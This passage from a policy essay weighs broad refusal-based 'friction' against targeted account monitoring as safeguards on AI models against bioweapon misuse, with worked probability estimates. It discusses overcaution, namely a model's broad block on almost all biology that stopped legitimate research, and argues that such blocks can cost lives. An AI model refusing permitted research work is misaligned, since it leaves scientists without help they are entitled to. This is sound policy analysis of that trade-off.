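For the public, broad friction on the strongest models should be the main safeguard, supported by verified access for biologists and account monitoring. The main objection is that this friction hinders research. Anthropic acknowledged that even the updated Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. People also disagree about how well friction works against states. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons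 programmes, but those states have their own experts and can use other companies' models.

### Whether one success is too many

A common-sense argument for friction in biology is that society can't allow even one successful attack, so developers can't wait for dangerous people to reveal themselves. The small model's results seem to contradict this argument, because a few people would cause nearly all of the harm from biological weapons. That share is far above the two-thirds crossover, and at the original rates targeting would prevent about five times as much harm as friction.

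Severity doesn't change that comparison. If every attack killed a hundred times as many people, friction and targeting would each prevent a hundred times as many deaths, and targeting would still be ahead. Friction would be better in biology only if targeting worked much worse there. That's plausible, because someone planning a single attack may have no record of misuse. If targeting stopped only 5% of attackers, friction that stopped 10% would be better.

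The evidence on this is mixed. The chikungunya platform returned quickly, which suggests that bans are weak. The bird flu researcher sent thousands of messages, however, which suggests that investigators may have plenty of time to notice a long project. OpenAI's view that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help also favours targeting. But if an attacker used several companies' models, each company would have only part of the record.

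Severity justifies more protection, because a developer should act on a much smaller chance of harm when the possible harm is enormous. It therefore supports using friction and targeting together. Suppose ten people attempt an attack, and each would succeed without safeguards. If friction has a 90% chance of stopping each person, which is very optimistic, the chance that all ten fail is only 35%. If targeting independently has a 90% chance of catching each person who gets past the friction, the chance that all ten fail rises to 90%.

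Blocking research can also lead to deaths. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI guidance without added protections would cause about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Friction that prevented a tenth of them would save 1,200 lives a year, but a long delay to one important vaccine or drug could lead to more deaths than that. Someone who thinks AI will greatly speed up medicine could reasonably oppose a broad block while taking the danger of an epidemic seriously.

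Anderljung and Hazell argue that the case for restricting a capability is stronger when doing so would block little legitimate use. Fable 5's original block on almost all biology did badly by that standard, and the narrower classifier does better. Anderljung and Hazell also accept that developers may be right not to release some systems, or at least not to publish their weights. Anyone who can't accept even one successful misuse should probably favour withholding the most dangerous capabilities from the public, because no refusal system or team of investigators will stop every attempt.
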